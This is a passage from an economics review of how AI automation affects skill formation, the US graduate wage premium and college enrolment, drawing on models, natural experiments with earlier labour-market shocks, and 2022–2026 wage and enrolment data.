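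Long-run growth in output per period is n^θ − 1, where n is the number of novices per expert and θ is larger when there are more exceptionally skilled experts. Ide's illustration sets θ at 0.5 and uses a discount factor that suggests periods of about ten years. If automation cuts n from 1.7 to 1.2, growth falls from 30 to 10 percent per period. Output first jumps by 68 percent, because machines do the routine work better and more experts can produce. After three periods, output is no higher than it would have been without the automation, and it then falls behind.

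Novices would pay to stay with a top expert, but they have no savings and can't borrow against skill they don't yet have. They can only offer their labour, at a wage no lower than zero, and automation makes that labour less useful. The best experts therefore cut positions that are worth more to the novices than the experts save by automating.

AI could instead speed up growth if it saves experts enough time to run more projects and take on more novices in total. Ide thinks the early evidence on junior hiring fits displacement better, but notes that it doesn't show where the displaced juniors went. Research on other shocks suggests that a worse start to a career has lasting effects. For instance, economists who graduated into weak job markets got jobs at lower-ranked institutions and later produced less research.

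### How a degree can lose value while senior pay holds

Starting pay can be misleading in both models. In the slow-learning economy of Afrouzi and colleagues, workers earn more per unit of skill because they are scarce. In Ide's model, weaker experts have to pay novices more because they have less to teach them. A junior displaced from a top firm to a weaker one may therefore earn more at first but less for the rest of their career.

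A degree can also lose value if graduate careers become harder to start, even if pay at every stage stays the same. In the earlier example of a student whose gain starts small and rises, the degree had a net value of $362,000 at a discount rate of 3 percent. If she has to wait three years for her first graduate job and earns the non-graduate wage until then, her degree is worth about $283,000, or 22 percent less. If she instead faces a one-in-ten chance of never getting a graduate job, its expected value falls by $53,000.

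A shortage of juniors now should lead to a shortage of experienced people later. That would raise senior pay and restore some of the degree's value for those who do get a first job. But a dollar earned in 20 years is worth only 55 cents to a student today at a discount rate of 3 percent, and 15 cents at 10 percent.

### Which models include a decision about a degree?

Of the models in this section, only Palazzo's has an explicit choice between college and other paths. *AI and Human Capital Accumulation* (Lu and Ma, 2026) lets people choose how much skill to build when they expect AI to arrive. The model assumes that AI narrows the wage premium for middle-skill workers and raises the return to top expertise, so it can't be evidence for those effects. In Peterson's model, an education planner who overlooks AI's effect on wages makes the choice for everyone.

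| Model | Whose work AI takes over | What people choose | Do those choices change wages? | Does the graduate premium fall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palazzo | Varies by field, and some fields gain demand | College subject, manual work or no training | Yes | No figure, but pay on every path stays within 6% of its old level |
| Althoff and Reichardt | Workers in many jobs, especially office jobs | Occupation, and so what to learn | Yes | No figure, but the 90–10 wage ratio falls by 24% |
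| Afrouzi and colleagues | Juniors | When to become a manager | Yes | Not in the model, but managers' extra pay is small if learning is slow |
| Ide | Novices | Which expert to work for | Yes, but wages can't go below zero | Not in the model |
| Lu and Ma | Mainly middle-skill workers | How much skill and savings to build up | Yes | Yes for middle skills, no for top expertise |
| Peterson | People with the skills AI teaches well | How to divide teaching time (a planner decides) | No, wages depend only on AI | Only pay for the replaced skill falls |

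Bloom and colleagues, and Acemoglu and Restrepo, predict a clear fall in the wage premium using models with a fixed number of graduates. No model in the table both lets people choose a degree and calculates the effect on the premium.

Althoff and Reichardt suggest adding educational choice to their model. Falling enrolment would then restore part of the premium, as in the race model. But the recovery would probably be weak, because simplification lets employers hire less-skilled workers for skilled jobs, which amounts to a higher elasticity of substitution (σ) between the two groups.

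In the model by Afrouzi and colleagues, lower enrolment could make matters worse if people needed a degree to start as juniors in a profession. If slow learning made that career less attractive, fewer would enrol, and the profession would later have fewer managers to create new tasks. The next generation of juniors would then have less to learn from, giving young people another reason not to enrol.

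## Did enrolment respond to earlier changes in technology and demand?

Robots, imports and housing booms have changed the job market in some places far more than in others. Economists use these differences as natural experiments, comparing enrolment in the places a shock hit hard and the places it mostly missed. The comparisons show how strongly young people respond to jobs and pay, which most of the models had to assume. In nearly every case, the shock changed what people could earn without a degree.

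### When low-skill jobs disappeared

Di Giacomo and Lerch (2023), in *Automation and Human Capital Adjustment*, studied the spread of industrial robots in the United States between 1993 and 2007 by comparing 722 commuting zones, which are clusters of counties where people live and work. No survey counts robots by zone, so they divided each industry's national robot purchases among the zones according to where the industry's workers were in 1990. A boom in car sales could raise both robot purchases and hiring, which would hide the effect of the robots, so they used only the part of robot adoption that they could predict from adoption in the same industries in seven European countries.

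In Lerch (2023), *The Effects of Industrial Robots on U.S. Local Labor Markets*, a thesis that includes the study as a chapter, one more robot per thousand workers raised the share of working-age people in college by 0.30 to 0.35 percentage points, or about four students per robot. The margin of error is wide, with a 95 percent range in the college records data from less than one student per robot to about seven.

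Two-year colleges, usually called community colleges, took about nine-tenths of the extra undergraduates. The effect on four-year colleges was a quarter as large and too small to distinguish from zero. People aged 19 to 34 made up 70 percent of the response, and many of them were probably putting off full-time work. Only one in 100 workers who lose their jobs enrols at a public college, according to the Community College Research Center's *Displaced Workers and Public College Enrollment*.

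Robots could raise enrolment by lowering the pay that students give up while studying or by raising the premium they earn afterwards. Di Giacomo and Lerch concluded that the first effect explains their results, because robots cut the pay of people with two-year degrees about as much as the pay of people who never went to college. In an earlier blog post, they had also credited the growing wage gap. The pay of people with four-year degrees fell less, so the four-year premium rose in the affected zones, yet four-year enrolment there hardly changed.

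In Germany, the response came at a higher level of education. In *Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues compared 402 German regions between 1994 and 2014. For each additional robot per thousand workers, the share of workers under 30 with a university degree rose by 0.11 percentage points, and the share with an apprenticeship fell by 0.09 points. Factories mostly kept their existing workers and moved many of them to other tasks. Young people would otherwise have entered about half of the lost manufacturing jobs, so the response came more through jobs than through existing workers' wages.

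These figures count completed degrees, so they are more informative about graduate supply than enrolment figures. But they cover people who work in a region, including those who grew up elsewhere. Dauth and colleagues also found that robots drew workers from other regions into local service jobs, and some of the additional young graduates may have arrived that way.

Office machines affected women most. Chuan and Zhang (2023), in *Non-college Occupations, Workplace Routinization, and the Gender Gap in College Enrollment*, studied routinisation, in which machines take over work that follows explicit rules, such as typing and filing. In 1970, more than 70 percent of young American women working without a college education were in such occupations. Typists' share of jobs fell by 95 percent over the next thirty years.

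One study used census data for 1960–2000 on 18- to 25-year-olds who had finished high school. It predicted how fast office work would disappear in each commuting zone from the zone's mix of industries in 1950 and the office tasks mentioned in newspaper job advertisements. When the share of routine jobs fell by 1 percentage point, the share of young women who had ever enrolled in college rose by about 0.6 points. Controlling for pay in analytical jobs hardly changed the result, which suggests that women enrolled because their alternatives to college got worse.

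The estimate for men was 0.44 points, but it was too imprecise to rule out zero or to show that men responded less than women to the loss of a given number of jobs. The clearer difference is that far fewer men held these jobs.

It is less certain how much of the growth in enrolment routinisation explains. In a 2022 draft, Chuan and Zhang used a model of schooling and job choices to attribute 63 percent of the growth in women's enrolment between 1980 and 2000, and 23 percent of the growth in men's, to routinisation. Their 2023 version attributes 4 of 9 percentage points (44 percent) for women and 1.6 of 2 points (80 percent) for men, although their 2025 summary describes men's enrolment as largely unaffected. The 0.6-point estimate for women is the same in both versions and deserves more trust than any of the shares. These figures don't show how many of the women finished a degree or which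 kind of college they attended.

Import competition had similar effects at a lower level of schooling. Greenland and Lopresti (2016), in *Import exposure and human capital adjustment*, found that American high-school graduation rates rose most in the areas that faced the most competition from Chinese imports between 1990 and 2007. An earlier draft, Greenland and Lopresti (2013), *The Good News About Disappearing Jobs*, found that the dropout rate in 2007 was about half a percentage point lower in an area at the 75th percentile of exposure than in one at the 25th. Greenland and Lopresti argued that imports had removed the jobs that dropouts would have taken.

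Part of the rise in graduation may reflect how officials count graduates. If families in a struggling area move their children from private to public schools, or if students earn an ordinary diploma instead of passing an equivalency test, the measured rate can rise without anyone getting more schooling. *Does Enrollment Lead to Completion?* (Burga and Turner, 2023) examines the problem of measuring attainment in local areas.

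Lerch found that Chinese imports and robots raised college enrolment by similar amounts when the two shocks are measured on the same scale. Lerch also cites Hickman and Olney, who found that offshoring and immigration raised enrolment at community colleges, mainly among older students.

### When low-skill jobs boomed

If people go to college when low-skill jobs disappear, fewer should enrol when those jobs become more plentiful. *Housing Booms and Busts, Labor Market Opportunities, and College Attendance* (Charles, Hurst and Notowidigdo, 2018) tested this by comparing American cities where house prices soared with cities where they didn't. The housing boom improved job prospects for young men and women and lowered college enrolment, mostly at two-year colleges.

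Enrolment generally recovered after the housing boom ended, but the people who had reached college age during it still had less education years later. Chicago Booth's *How the Housing Boom Led to a Bust in College Attendance* reports that attendance was lowest among people born in 1979, who turned 18 as the boom began, and that many more of them already had jobs at 20. Charles and colleagues estimate that the boom explains about a quarter of the recent slowdown in college attainment, slightly less than the 30 percent in their working paper. The boom is one more reason the supply of American graduates grew slowly while the premium was high.

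A housing boom also makes parents who own homes richer. *Impact of Parental Wealth On College Enrollment and Attainment*, a conference paper, found that changes in family housing wealth when children were 13 to 17 affected whether they attended and finished college, and which colleges they chose. If the extra wealth helped some families pay for college, better jobs must have drawn more people away from college than the fall in enrolment suggests.

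Fracking, a method of extracting oil and gas from shale rock, is a rarer case of a new technology that raised demand for less-educated workers. Cascio and Narayan (2022), in *Who Needs a Fracking Education?*, compared areas with more and less shale before and after fracking spread. In the average area with shale, the dropout rate among teenage boys was 1 percentage point higher between 2011 and 2015 than it would have been without fracking.

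In a 2015 working paper, Cascio and Narayan found that earnings rose more for young men than for teenage boys, which suggests that the boys were responding to the wages they expected to earn later as well as those they could earn immediately. They also found a weaker response to a given change in earnings than older studies had.

In *Tight Labor Markets and the Demand for Education* (2005), Black, McKinnish and Sanders studied the coal boom of the 1970s and the bust of the 1980s in Kentucky and Pennsylvania. High-school enrolment in coal counties fell during the boom, relative to counties without coal, and rose during the bust. They estimated that a lasting 10 percent rise in low-skill earnings could cut high-school enrolment by as much as 5 to 7 percent.

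Lerch cites a 2016 study by David Atkin, who found that growth in export manufacturing also increased high-school dropout in Mexico. For every 25 new jobs, about one student left school after grade 9 instead of staying to grade 12.

*How does globalization affect educational attainment?* (Liu, 2019) compared 15 age groups in 324 Chinese prefectures between 1990 and 2004. High-school education grew more where China cut its tariffs on foreign machinery and on inputs that take a lot of low-skill labour to make. Export growth in low-skill industries had the opposite effect.

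Governments can also raise low-skill pay directly. Diverse: Issues In Higher Education's *As Minimum Wages Rise, Community College Enrollments Decline* reports that enrolment at two-year colleges fell 4.6 percent after American minimum wages rose 8 percent or more, and stayed lower for the next five years. The drop was 6.1 percent among part-time students and 2.4 percent among full-time students. Enrolment at four-year colleges didn't change significantly.

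### How strong is the supply response?

Estimating the supply response, η, requires both the change in pay and the change in the number of graduates, and few of these studies report both. The housing and German robot results can't be converted into estimates of η without more information about pay. The coal and fracking results are about high school, and many of the boys who dropped out would probably never have gone to university.

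The minimum-wage result gives a rough estimate of how the relative supply of graduates responds to the premium. An 8 percent rise in the minimum wage lowers the premium by about 7.7 log points for someone who would otherwise earn the minimum. Suppose 20 percent of each generation attends a two-year college and 40 percent ends up with a degree. A 4.6 percent drop in two-year enrolment then means that 0.9 percent of the generation no longer goes to college. If all of them count as lost graduates, relative supply falls by about 3.8 log points. If only one in six would have gone on to a four-year degree, it falls by 0.6 log points.

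In Chuan and Zhang's 2023 model, the routinisation of office work raised women's enrolment by 4 percentage points between 1980 and 2000. If half of these additional students graduated and 30 percent of their generation had degrees, the relative supply of women graduates rose by about 9.5 log points. The overall graduate wage premium rose by about 24 log points over roughly the same period, but routinisation caused only part of that rise.

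| Evidence | Change in premium (log points) | Change in relative supply (log points) | Rough η |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum wage, one in six would have earned a four-year degree | −7.7 | −0.6 | 0.1 |
| Minimum wage, everyone counts as a lost graduate | −7.7 | −3.8 | 0.5 |
| Office work, routinisation caused all of the premium's rise | +24 | +9.5 | 0.4 |
| Office work, routinisation caused half of the rise | +12 | +9.5 | 0.8 |

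For four-year degrees, the robot study suggests the low end of this range, because the local premium rose but enrolment barely did. The table's assumptions are loose, but all the results are below 1. This is consistent with the weak national response after 1980, and it makes the very strong response in the tuition simulations by Heckman and colleagues look even less likely.

### Why might local estimates miss the national response?

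The table compares commuting zones, so it could leave out much of the enrolment response to national wages. If computers raised the graduate premium throughout the country and enrolment rose equally in every zone, the comparison would show no effect.

This probably matters most for four-year degrees, because many graduates look for work outside the area where they grew up. Lerch cites a study by Branco and colleagues, who found that people born in states with more robots were more likely to earn a bachelor's degree. When Lerch measured robots across a whole state, which contains 15 commuting zones on average, enrolment at four-year colleges also rose where there were more robots, even when the measure left out the student's own zone. Community college students seem to respond to the local job market, and university students to a wider one.

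Robots also reduced the number of students moving into an affected zone, though they didn't cause more students to leave. Most of the students who stayed away probably enrolled at another college, so their absence lowers the local estimate without lowering national enrolment. In the robot study, this makes the local effect about 14 percent smaller than the effect on people who already lived in the zone.

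Other differences make a national response smaller than a local one. Graduates from one town can work anywhere, so an increase in their number hardly changes what graduates earn, but a national increase lowers the premium and discourages some of the next students. With η at 0.5, the formula for tuition subsidies implies that 76 percent of a rise in relative supply would remain after this feedback if σ is 1.6, and 89 percent if σ is 4. Community colleges can also take extra students quickly because most admit anyone who applies, while selective universities might have no room for a national surge.

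### Would students respond the same way to falling graduate pay?

High-skill automation lowers graduates' wages, whereas nearly all of these shocks changed what people could earn without a degree. A boom in low-skill jobs also lowers the graduate wage premium, but it affects the decision to enrol differently because it raises the wage students give up while they study.

The student in the earlier example can earn $40,000 without a degree and $68,000 with one. Either cutting graduate pay by 10 percent or raising non-graduate pay by 11 percent lowers the wage ratio from 1.70 to 1.53, but the two changes reduce the value of her degree by different amounts, as the table shows.

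| Change in pay | Loss at a 3% discount rate | Loss at a 10% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate pay falls 10% permanently | $144,000 | $50,000 |
| Non-graduate pay rises 11% permanently | $111,000 | $48,000 |
| Non-graduate pay rises 11% for her four years of study only | $17,000 | $15,000 |

A permanent change in graduate pay has a broadly similar effect on enrolment to a permanent change in non-graduate pay. But a boom that students expect to end soon should matter much less than a lasting fall in graduate pay, particularly to patient students. If the students who skipped college during the housing boom saw it as temporary, the supply response to high-skill automation could be several times stronger than the response to the boom suggests. The difference would be smaller if they expected the boom to last or needed the money straight away. The teenage boys in fracking areas seem to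 have thought at least partly about later earnings.

The students who responded to these shocks mostly went to community colleges or were deciding whether to finish high school. High-skill automation would instead mainly affect people considering a four-year degree, who tend to have better-off parents and better grades. They are less likely to need a wage at 18, which would weaken their response to a job boom. They also have more to lose from a fall in graduate pay, because they are more likely to finish their degree.

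There is little direct evidence of how enrolment responds when graduate pay falls. American enrolment weakened when the premium fell in the 1970s, but the Vietnam draft also ended then, so the cause is unclear. Engineering enrolment has repeatedly fallen when engineers' prospects worsened, though students who avoid engineering can choose another degree. In the robot study, new students avoided zones with more robots, where graduates' pay had also fallen, and Lerch thinks the lower pay may be the reason. Those students changed where they studied, but probably not whether they studied.

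A pay reform in Israel isolates the effect of the reward for a degree better, although there the reward rose. Kibbutzim, which are collective communities, used to pay their members about equally whatever their education, but many began to pay market wages from the late 1990s. Abramitzky, Lavy and Segev (2019) found that young people from these communities then became more likely to earn a bachelor's degree, especially in science and computing. This shows that students respond to the reward itself, but because the return started from almost nothing, it is weak evidence of how they would respond to a 10 percent fall from today's level.

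Whether students respond equally to rises and falls is also unclear. Enrolment in coal counties responded to both rises and falls in low-skill wages, and community-college enrolment fell in the housing boom and recovered in the bust. But *Impact of Parental Wealth On College Enrollment and Attainment* found that the housing boom and bust had effects of different sizes. None of these studies tests the prediction of Athreya and Eberly's dropout model that a fall in the premium discourages more people than an equal rise attracts.

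Even when enrolment recovers fully, the people who missed college often don't go back. The generation that came of age during the housing boom remained less educated after the boom's jobs had gone. If graduate pay fell for a few years and then recovered, many of the people who had skipped university in the meantime would probably still lack degrees, and graduates would be scarcer for decades.

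## What has happened to the premium since generative AI arrived?

The graduate wage premium in the United States has started to fall. José Azar, Mireia Giné and Javier Sanz-Espín used the government's monthly household survey to compare the hourly pay of workers with at least a bachelor's degree with that of everyone else. According to their abstract, posted on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, the premium fell from 62.6 log points in 2022 to 57.5 in 2026. It is back at its mid-1990s level, according to The College Investor's *Student Debt Hit $1.86 Trillion As The Payoff From A College Degree* (2026).

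After inflation, graduates' hourly wages fell by about 2 percent over those four years, the first such drop in data that go back to 1979. Wages for workers without degrees rose by about 3.3 percent. About three-fifths of the fall in the premium therefore came from their rising pay, and the rest from falling pay among graduates.

The true fall may be somewhat larger, because the Census Bureau has changed how it reports the pay of very high earners. To protect their privacy, it replaced their exact pay with a fixed cap until April 2023, and since then it has used an average that it recalculates every month. According to *Practice Makes Perfect* (2026), a study of returns to schooling in the AI era, this switch automatically raised the recorded pay of top earners. Most of them have degrees, so a series that ignored the switch would understate the fall.

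The premium was already falling before generative AI. The San Francisco Fed's *Falling College Wage Premiums by Race and Ethnicity*, which compares graduates with high-school graduates only, finds that it fell from about 79 percent in the mid-2010s to about 75 percent in 2022, or 2.3 log points. The decline since 2022 has been several times faster, though the two series compare different groups of workers.

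### Did demand for graduates fall?

Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín applied the race model to data from 1914 to 2026 and concluded that relative demand for graduates has fallen since 2022, the first sustained fall in the series. According to The College Investor, they found that demand fell every year while the number of graduates kept growing, and they attribute the lower premium to weaker demand.

As before, the inferred change in demand is σ·p + x, where p is the change in the premium and x is the growth in relative supply. The premium fell by 5.1 log points, so inferred demand fell only if relative supply grew by less than 5.1 × σ log points. The table shows the inferred change in demand over the whole four years, in log points.

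| Growth in relative supply | σ = 1.62 | σ = 2.5 | σ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 log point a year | −4.3 | −8.8 | −16.4 |
| 2 log points a year | −0.3 | −4.8 | −12.4 |
| 3 log points a year | +3.7 | −0.8 | −8.4 |

Between 1999 and 2017, the relative supply of graduates grew by about 2 log points a year. If that pace continued and σ is 1.62, demand for graduates has stopped growing, and the additional graduates explain nearly all of the fall in the premium. If σ is 4, they explain only 2 points of the 5.1-point fall, and demand has dropped by 12 points.

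It isn't obvious which σ to use. The estimate of 4 describes the long run, and firms have had little time to adapt their technology since 2022, which favours a lower value. But Bengali and colleagues, using yearly data, put σ at about 6 for recent decades. In every cell of the table, demand grew more slowly than it did between 1999 and 2017, so the slowdown is a safer conclusion than the fall.

The inferred change in demand also depends on how supply is measured, and an error of 1 log point a year in supply shifts it by 4 points. Autor and colleagues split people with some college but no degree evenly between graduates and non-graduates, while the new wage comparison counts them all as non-graduates. Researchers must also choose whether to count people or hours, and only the count of hours falls when graduates lose their jobs.

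The Cleveland Fed (2025) warned that a falling premium does not necessarily mean falling demand for graduates. Their relative supply had been growing particularly fast, so the premium might have fallen further if demand had not kept rising.

### How much of the fall can AI account for?

Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín estimated AI's part from an index that scores each occupation between 0 and 1, according to the share of its tasks that a large language model could do or speed up. In 2022, the average graduate worked in an occupation with a score of 0.473, and the average non-graduate in one with a score of 0.302. After 2022, wages grew more slowly in occupations with higher scores. By 2026, an occupation with a score of 1 would have lost 8.6 log points relative to one with a score of 0. The calculation is then:

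- Graduates lost 0.473 × 8.6 = 4.1 log points.
- Non-graduates lost 0.302 × 8.6 = 2.6 log points.
- The difference, 1.5 log points, is 29 percent of the 5.1-point fall in the premium.

Their own figure is roughly 28 percent, and the small gap comes from rounding. The College Investor gives a range of 28 to 32 percent. Exposure to AI does not explain the other 3.6 points.

The researchers call the pattern noncausal. The calculation counts anything else that slowed pay in exposed occupations after 2022 as an effect of AI, which could make the share too high. It also leaves out some losses. A graduate who would have become an analyst but now works in a shop has lost far more than the slower growth of analysts' pay.

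### What happened to pay in exposed occupations?

In a companion paper, *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*, Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026) studied industries that rely on office and professional work, such as information, finance and legal services. They compared occupations with different exposure to generative AI in the same industry and year. Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, wages in more and less exposed occupations followed similar paths. By 2024, median pay in an occupation at the 90th percentile of exposure had fallen by 6.7 percent relative to one at the 10th percentile. In 2025 the gap was 4.9 percent. The researchers detected no change in the number of jobs.

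Pay for new positions fell further. In data from online CVs and job advertisements up to June 2026, the same difference in exposure lowered starting wages by 10.8 percent and advertised wages by 8.7 percent. Employers can offer new recruits less without cutting current employees' pay, so starting wages should fall first.

Junior positions had the largest losses, at 7.5 percent by 2026, compared with 3.2 percent for mid-level positions. The effect on senior positions was too small to distinguish from zero. Junior workers over 40 lost at least as much as those in their twenties, which suggests that the level of the job matters more than the worker's age. This fits the models in which AI takes over junior work.

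People in exposed occupations also moved between employers less often. Going from the 10th to the 90th percentile of exposure cut the rate of such moves by 2.8 percentage points, or 29 percent of its earlier level. Workers often get a raise by moving or threatening to, so fewer outside offers let employers hold pay down without losing staff.

This complicates the demand estimate, because the race model assumes a competitive labour market. If employers can now pay graduates less than their work is worth, the effect of employers' stronger bargaining position will appear in the model as a fall in demand. The error may be only partial, since Azar and colleagues point out that weaker demand for exposed tasks could itself have reduced outside offers.

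The size of the wage effect depends on how the researchers weight the data. Their main estimate for 2023–2025 is a loss of 7.8 log points when exposure goes from 0 to 1. Adjusting differently for the kinds of occupation that are exposed raises the loss to 11.6, and not adjusting lowers it to 2.1. If these figures replaced the 8.6 in the calculation above, AI's share of the fall in the premium would be 26, 39 or 7 percent. These estimates cover fewer industries and stop a year earlier, but they suggest that the 28 percent is very uncertain.

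### New graduates

*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, links graduates' college majors to their employment and earnings records. It ranks majors by exposure to AI, based on the jobs their graduates used to enter and the tasks AI could do in those jobs. After the release of ChatGPT, graduates of the most exposed majors became 5 percentage points less likely to have a job soon after graduation, relative to graduates of less exposed majors, and their earnings fell by 13 percent. Part of the loss came from a shift out of high-paying sectors such as information into retail and restaurants.

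Hill (2026), in *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market*, points out that these records follow people wherever they work, so they include graduates who end up working in a café. The gap between more and less exposed majors narrows over time, and the affected graduates switch jobs more often, which suggests that some take a poor first job and then move to a better one. They don't fully catch up within the period studied. Hill also notes that earnings in the most exposed group had begun to weaken before ChatGPT.

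Payroll records show a similar break for young workers. The Stanford institute SIEPR reports that Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found declining employment among early-career workers in exposed occupations, notably software developers and customer service representatives, while the number of older workers there held steady or grew. By mid-2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed jobs had fallen 19 percent relative to that of their less exposed peers. *You're (not) Hired* (2026), another Census working paper, finds a 12 percent fall over ten quarters for 22- to 24-year-olds in the most exposed industries and states. The main cause was fewer hires rather than more departures.

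These results for young workers cover non-graduates as well as graduates. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) found that 37 percent of workers in the most exposed quarter of occupations have no bachelor's degree. It also found that the fall in young workers' employment came from those without degrees, although unemployment among graduates in exposed occupations rose too, by 0.55 percentage points. To the extent that non-graduates lose office jobs to AI, it narrows the premium less.

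Broader surveys show much less damage. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) compared unemployment in June, July and August 2026 with earlier summers. The rate for recent graduates didn't spike or rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting those who want a job but aren't looking added nearly 2 percentage points to the rate but didn't change the conclusion. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* also found that young graduates were largely doing no worse than other young people.

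Both sets of findings can be right. If a tenth of new graduates come from the most exposed majors and their chance of having a job drops by 5 percentage points, employment among all new graduates drops by only 0.5 points, which a household survey could easily miss. Graduates who take work in a shop don't count as unemployed.

By the same reasoning, new graduates can have had little effect on the overall premium so far. The four graduating classes since 2022 make up about a tenth of all working graduates. If a tenth of these new graduates earned 13 percent less, average graduate pay would fall by about 0.1 percent. Even if all of them did, the premium would have fallen by 1.4 log points, about a quarter of the actual drop. Most of the fall must therefore come from graduates further into their careers and from rising pay among non-graduates.

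### Evidence from Beijing

Nearly all of this evidence is American. *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (2026) tests how education changes the effect of AI exposure on wages. Among workers with little education, greater exposure was associated with higher wages, which the researchers attribute to AI helping with tasks these workers would otherwise have struggled to do. The gain was smaller for workers with more education.

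The effect of AI exposure on the return to skill also depended on competition for jobs. Exposure raised the return where competition was weak, had roughly no effect where it was about average, and clearly lowered it where competition was strongest. The researchers conclude that AI narrows the skill premium both by making skills less necessary and by crowding workers into the same jobs.

The finding on education is consistent with Althoff and Reichardt's model of simplification, in which AI lets less-skilled workers do more demanding work. The finding on crowding is harder to interpret. AI may have drawn more people to these jobs, but they may also be crowded because many graduates in Beijing are looking for the same work or because employers have cut back for reasons unrelated to AI.

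### What else could explain the fall?

Tyler Cowen, the economist who posted the abstract on Marginal Revolution, added, "I do not see AI as driving these changes". He gave no reasons, but others have proposed several other explanations.

One possible explanation for weak graduate hiring is the end of the technology industry's hiring boom. Hill notes that technology jobs were already declining before ChatGPT. AEI's *Did the Canaries Just Die?* (2025) lists economic uncertainty and pandemic overhiring among the explanations offered for the weakness. Software work was central to the boom and is highly exposed to AI, so the effects of AI are difficult to separate from those of the boom's end. Unemployment risk in the most exposed occupations also began to rise in early 2022, well before ChatGPT's release.

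The hiring correction probably does not fully explain the wage results. Azar and colleagues found that starting wages fell most in the information industry, but also fell significantly in finance and professional services. The payroll study found losses among customer service representatives, who were not at the centre of the technology boom.

Rising interest rates are another possible cause. Iscenko and Curto Millet argue that some industries and firms are more sensitive to such shocks than others, and AI-exposed occupations may be concentrated in the sensitive ones. To account for this, Azar and colleagues compared occupations within the same firm and year. They also compared the same occupation across firms and cities, using small differences in what the job involved before ChatGPT. The estimated wage loss for a move from no exposure to full exposure grew from 14 log points to between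 21 and 26. This is good evidence that interest rates are not the only cause, but the size of the effect is less certain because these comparisons rely on starting wages that the data company Revelio partly estimates from job titles and other details.

Lambert and Schindler raise a similar objection about remote work, since most jobs that AI can help with can also be done from home. Controlling for remote work hardly changes the wage results. However, Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that unemployment among recent graduates in summer 2026 was higher in occupations with more remote work.

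The pandemic, rather than AI, may explain the wage gains of workers without degrees. Employers were short of staff, and low-paid workers got large raises, especially when they changed jobs. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) cites a 2023 study by David Autor and others, which estimated that this reversed about a third of the previous four decades' rise in wage inequality within three years, with no contribution from AI. That could explain why the gap between graduates and others was narrowing in 2022. It explains the later years less well, because those raises came early in the recovery. The gain of 3.3 percent over four years is also modest, while the fall in graduates' real wages is unusual.

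The slowdown in invention that Hassan and colleagues describe would lower the premium even without AI. But they forecast that the decline would be spread over many decades, much too slow to produce a 5-point drop in four years.

The Economic Policy Institute doubts that AI is behind the weakness among young graduates. It notes that as late as 2017 they were more likely than they are today to work in jobs that don't need a degree. This is a fair warning against treating today's market as uniquely bad, but in 2017 the market was still slowly recovering from the 2007–2009 recession, when graduates of all kinds struggled. The difference between fields more and less exposed to AI is better evidence, and it makes a fairly strong case that AI has had some effect. There is only a weak case that AI caused most of the fall in the premium, since even those who argue that AI had an effect attribute less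 than a third of the fall to it.

### Why enrolment can't yet have changed the premium much

The first students who could have considered ChatGPT when applying to university started in autumn 2023, and those on four-year courses will graduate in 2027. Most new bachelor's graduates in the 2022–2026 data therefore enrolled before the technology arrived, so the supply of graduates could hardly have changed in response.

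People who decided against university because of AI are already at work, so they affect the premium, but only slightly. Even if 2 in every 100 school-leavers had made that choice each year, they would make up only about 0.2 percent of the workforce by 2026. The change in the premium so far is therefore close to what the models predict for a fixed number of graduates.

Students also need time to notice that wages have changed. According to a Goldman Sachs analysis described by Fortune (2026), students have historically taken a few years to adjust their choices of major, because they first have to see how recent graduates fare and can't easily undo choices made early in college. Goldman Sachs adds that they may adjust faster this time because AI gets so much attention.

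Gaur (2026), in *On-the-job Learning and Automation in Career Paths*, models a similar but slower adjustment among young workers, who choose their first occupation partly for what it will teach them. When automation affects an occupation, fewer people start there, which in the longer run reduces the effect on relative wages. The four years since generative AI arrived are too short for much of that adjustment to appear in national pay data.

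If AI lowered the premium by 1.5 log points and then stopped improving, changes in enrolment could eventually undo part of the fall. With η at 1, the long-run formula gives a lasting fall of roughly 0.9 points if σ is 1.6 and 1.2 points if σ is 4. But AI is still improving, so from 2027 on the premium will reflect both new automation and the first changes in the number of graduates, and wage data alone won't be enough to separate their effects.

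## Are students already changing what they study?

Young people affect graduate wages by choosing whether to take a degree and which subject to study. In the race model, only the choice to take a degree changes the relative supply of graduates. A student who picks nursing over computing mainly affects how pay differs among graduates. In the United States, students have recently been leaving computing in large numbers, while the share of school leavers going to college has hardly changed.

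### Are fewer people going to college?

The latest American figures come from the National Student Clearinghouse, a nonprofit that collects records from colleges with 97 percent of the country's enrolments. The table shows changes from a year earlier, taken from its Research Center's *Final Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026), *Final Spring Enrollment Trends* (2026) and *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026).

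| Undergraduate enrolment | Autumn 2025 | Spring 2026 | Autumn 2026 (preliminary) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All undergraduates | +1.2% | +1.3% | +0.6% |
| Community colleges | +3.0% | +3.1% | +1.2% |
| Public four-year colleges | +1.4% | +1.5% | +0.3% |
| Private non-profit four-year colleges | −1.6% | −0.1% | 0.0% |
| Bachelor's programmes | +0.9% | +1.0% | – |
| Associate (two-year) programmes | +2.2% | +1.3% | – |
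| Certificate programmes | +1.9% | +10.2% | – |

Enrolment in certificates, which are short and mostly vocational, has grown quickly. Community colleges had 752,000 certificate students in autumn 2025, 28 percent more than four years earlier. But there is little sign that certificates are replacing degrees. Bachelor's programmes gained 85,000 students in spring 2026, almost as many as certificates did, according to the National Student Clearinghouse's *Spring 2026 Enrollment Trends* (2026). Enrolment at two-year colleges that mainly prepare students to transfer to a university grew by 5.5 percent that spring, compared with 2.8 percent at those that focus on vocational courses.

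Provisional figures show that enrollment growth slowed to 0.6 percent in autumn 2026. About 46 percent of institutions had reported, and the Clearinghouse's Matthew Holsapple avoided calling the result a decline, according to Palmer and Knott (2026) in *Preliminary Enrollment Data Shows Slower Growth*. The year before, the preliminary estimate for all undergraduates was a 2.4 percent rise, as The Washington Times (2025) reported, but the final figure was 1.2 percent. Another downward revision of 1.2 percentage points would turn the latest rise into a 0.6 percent fall.

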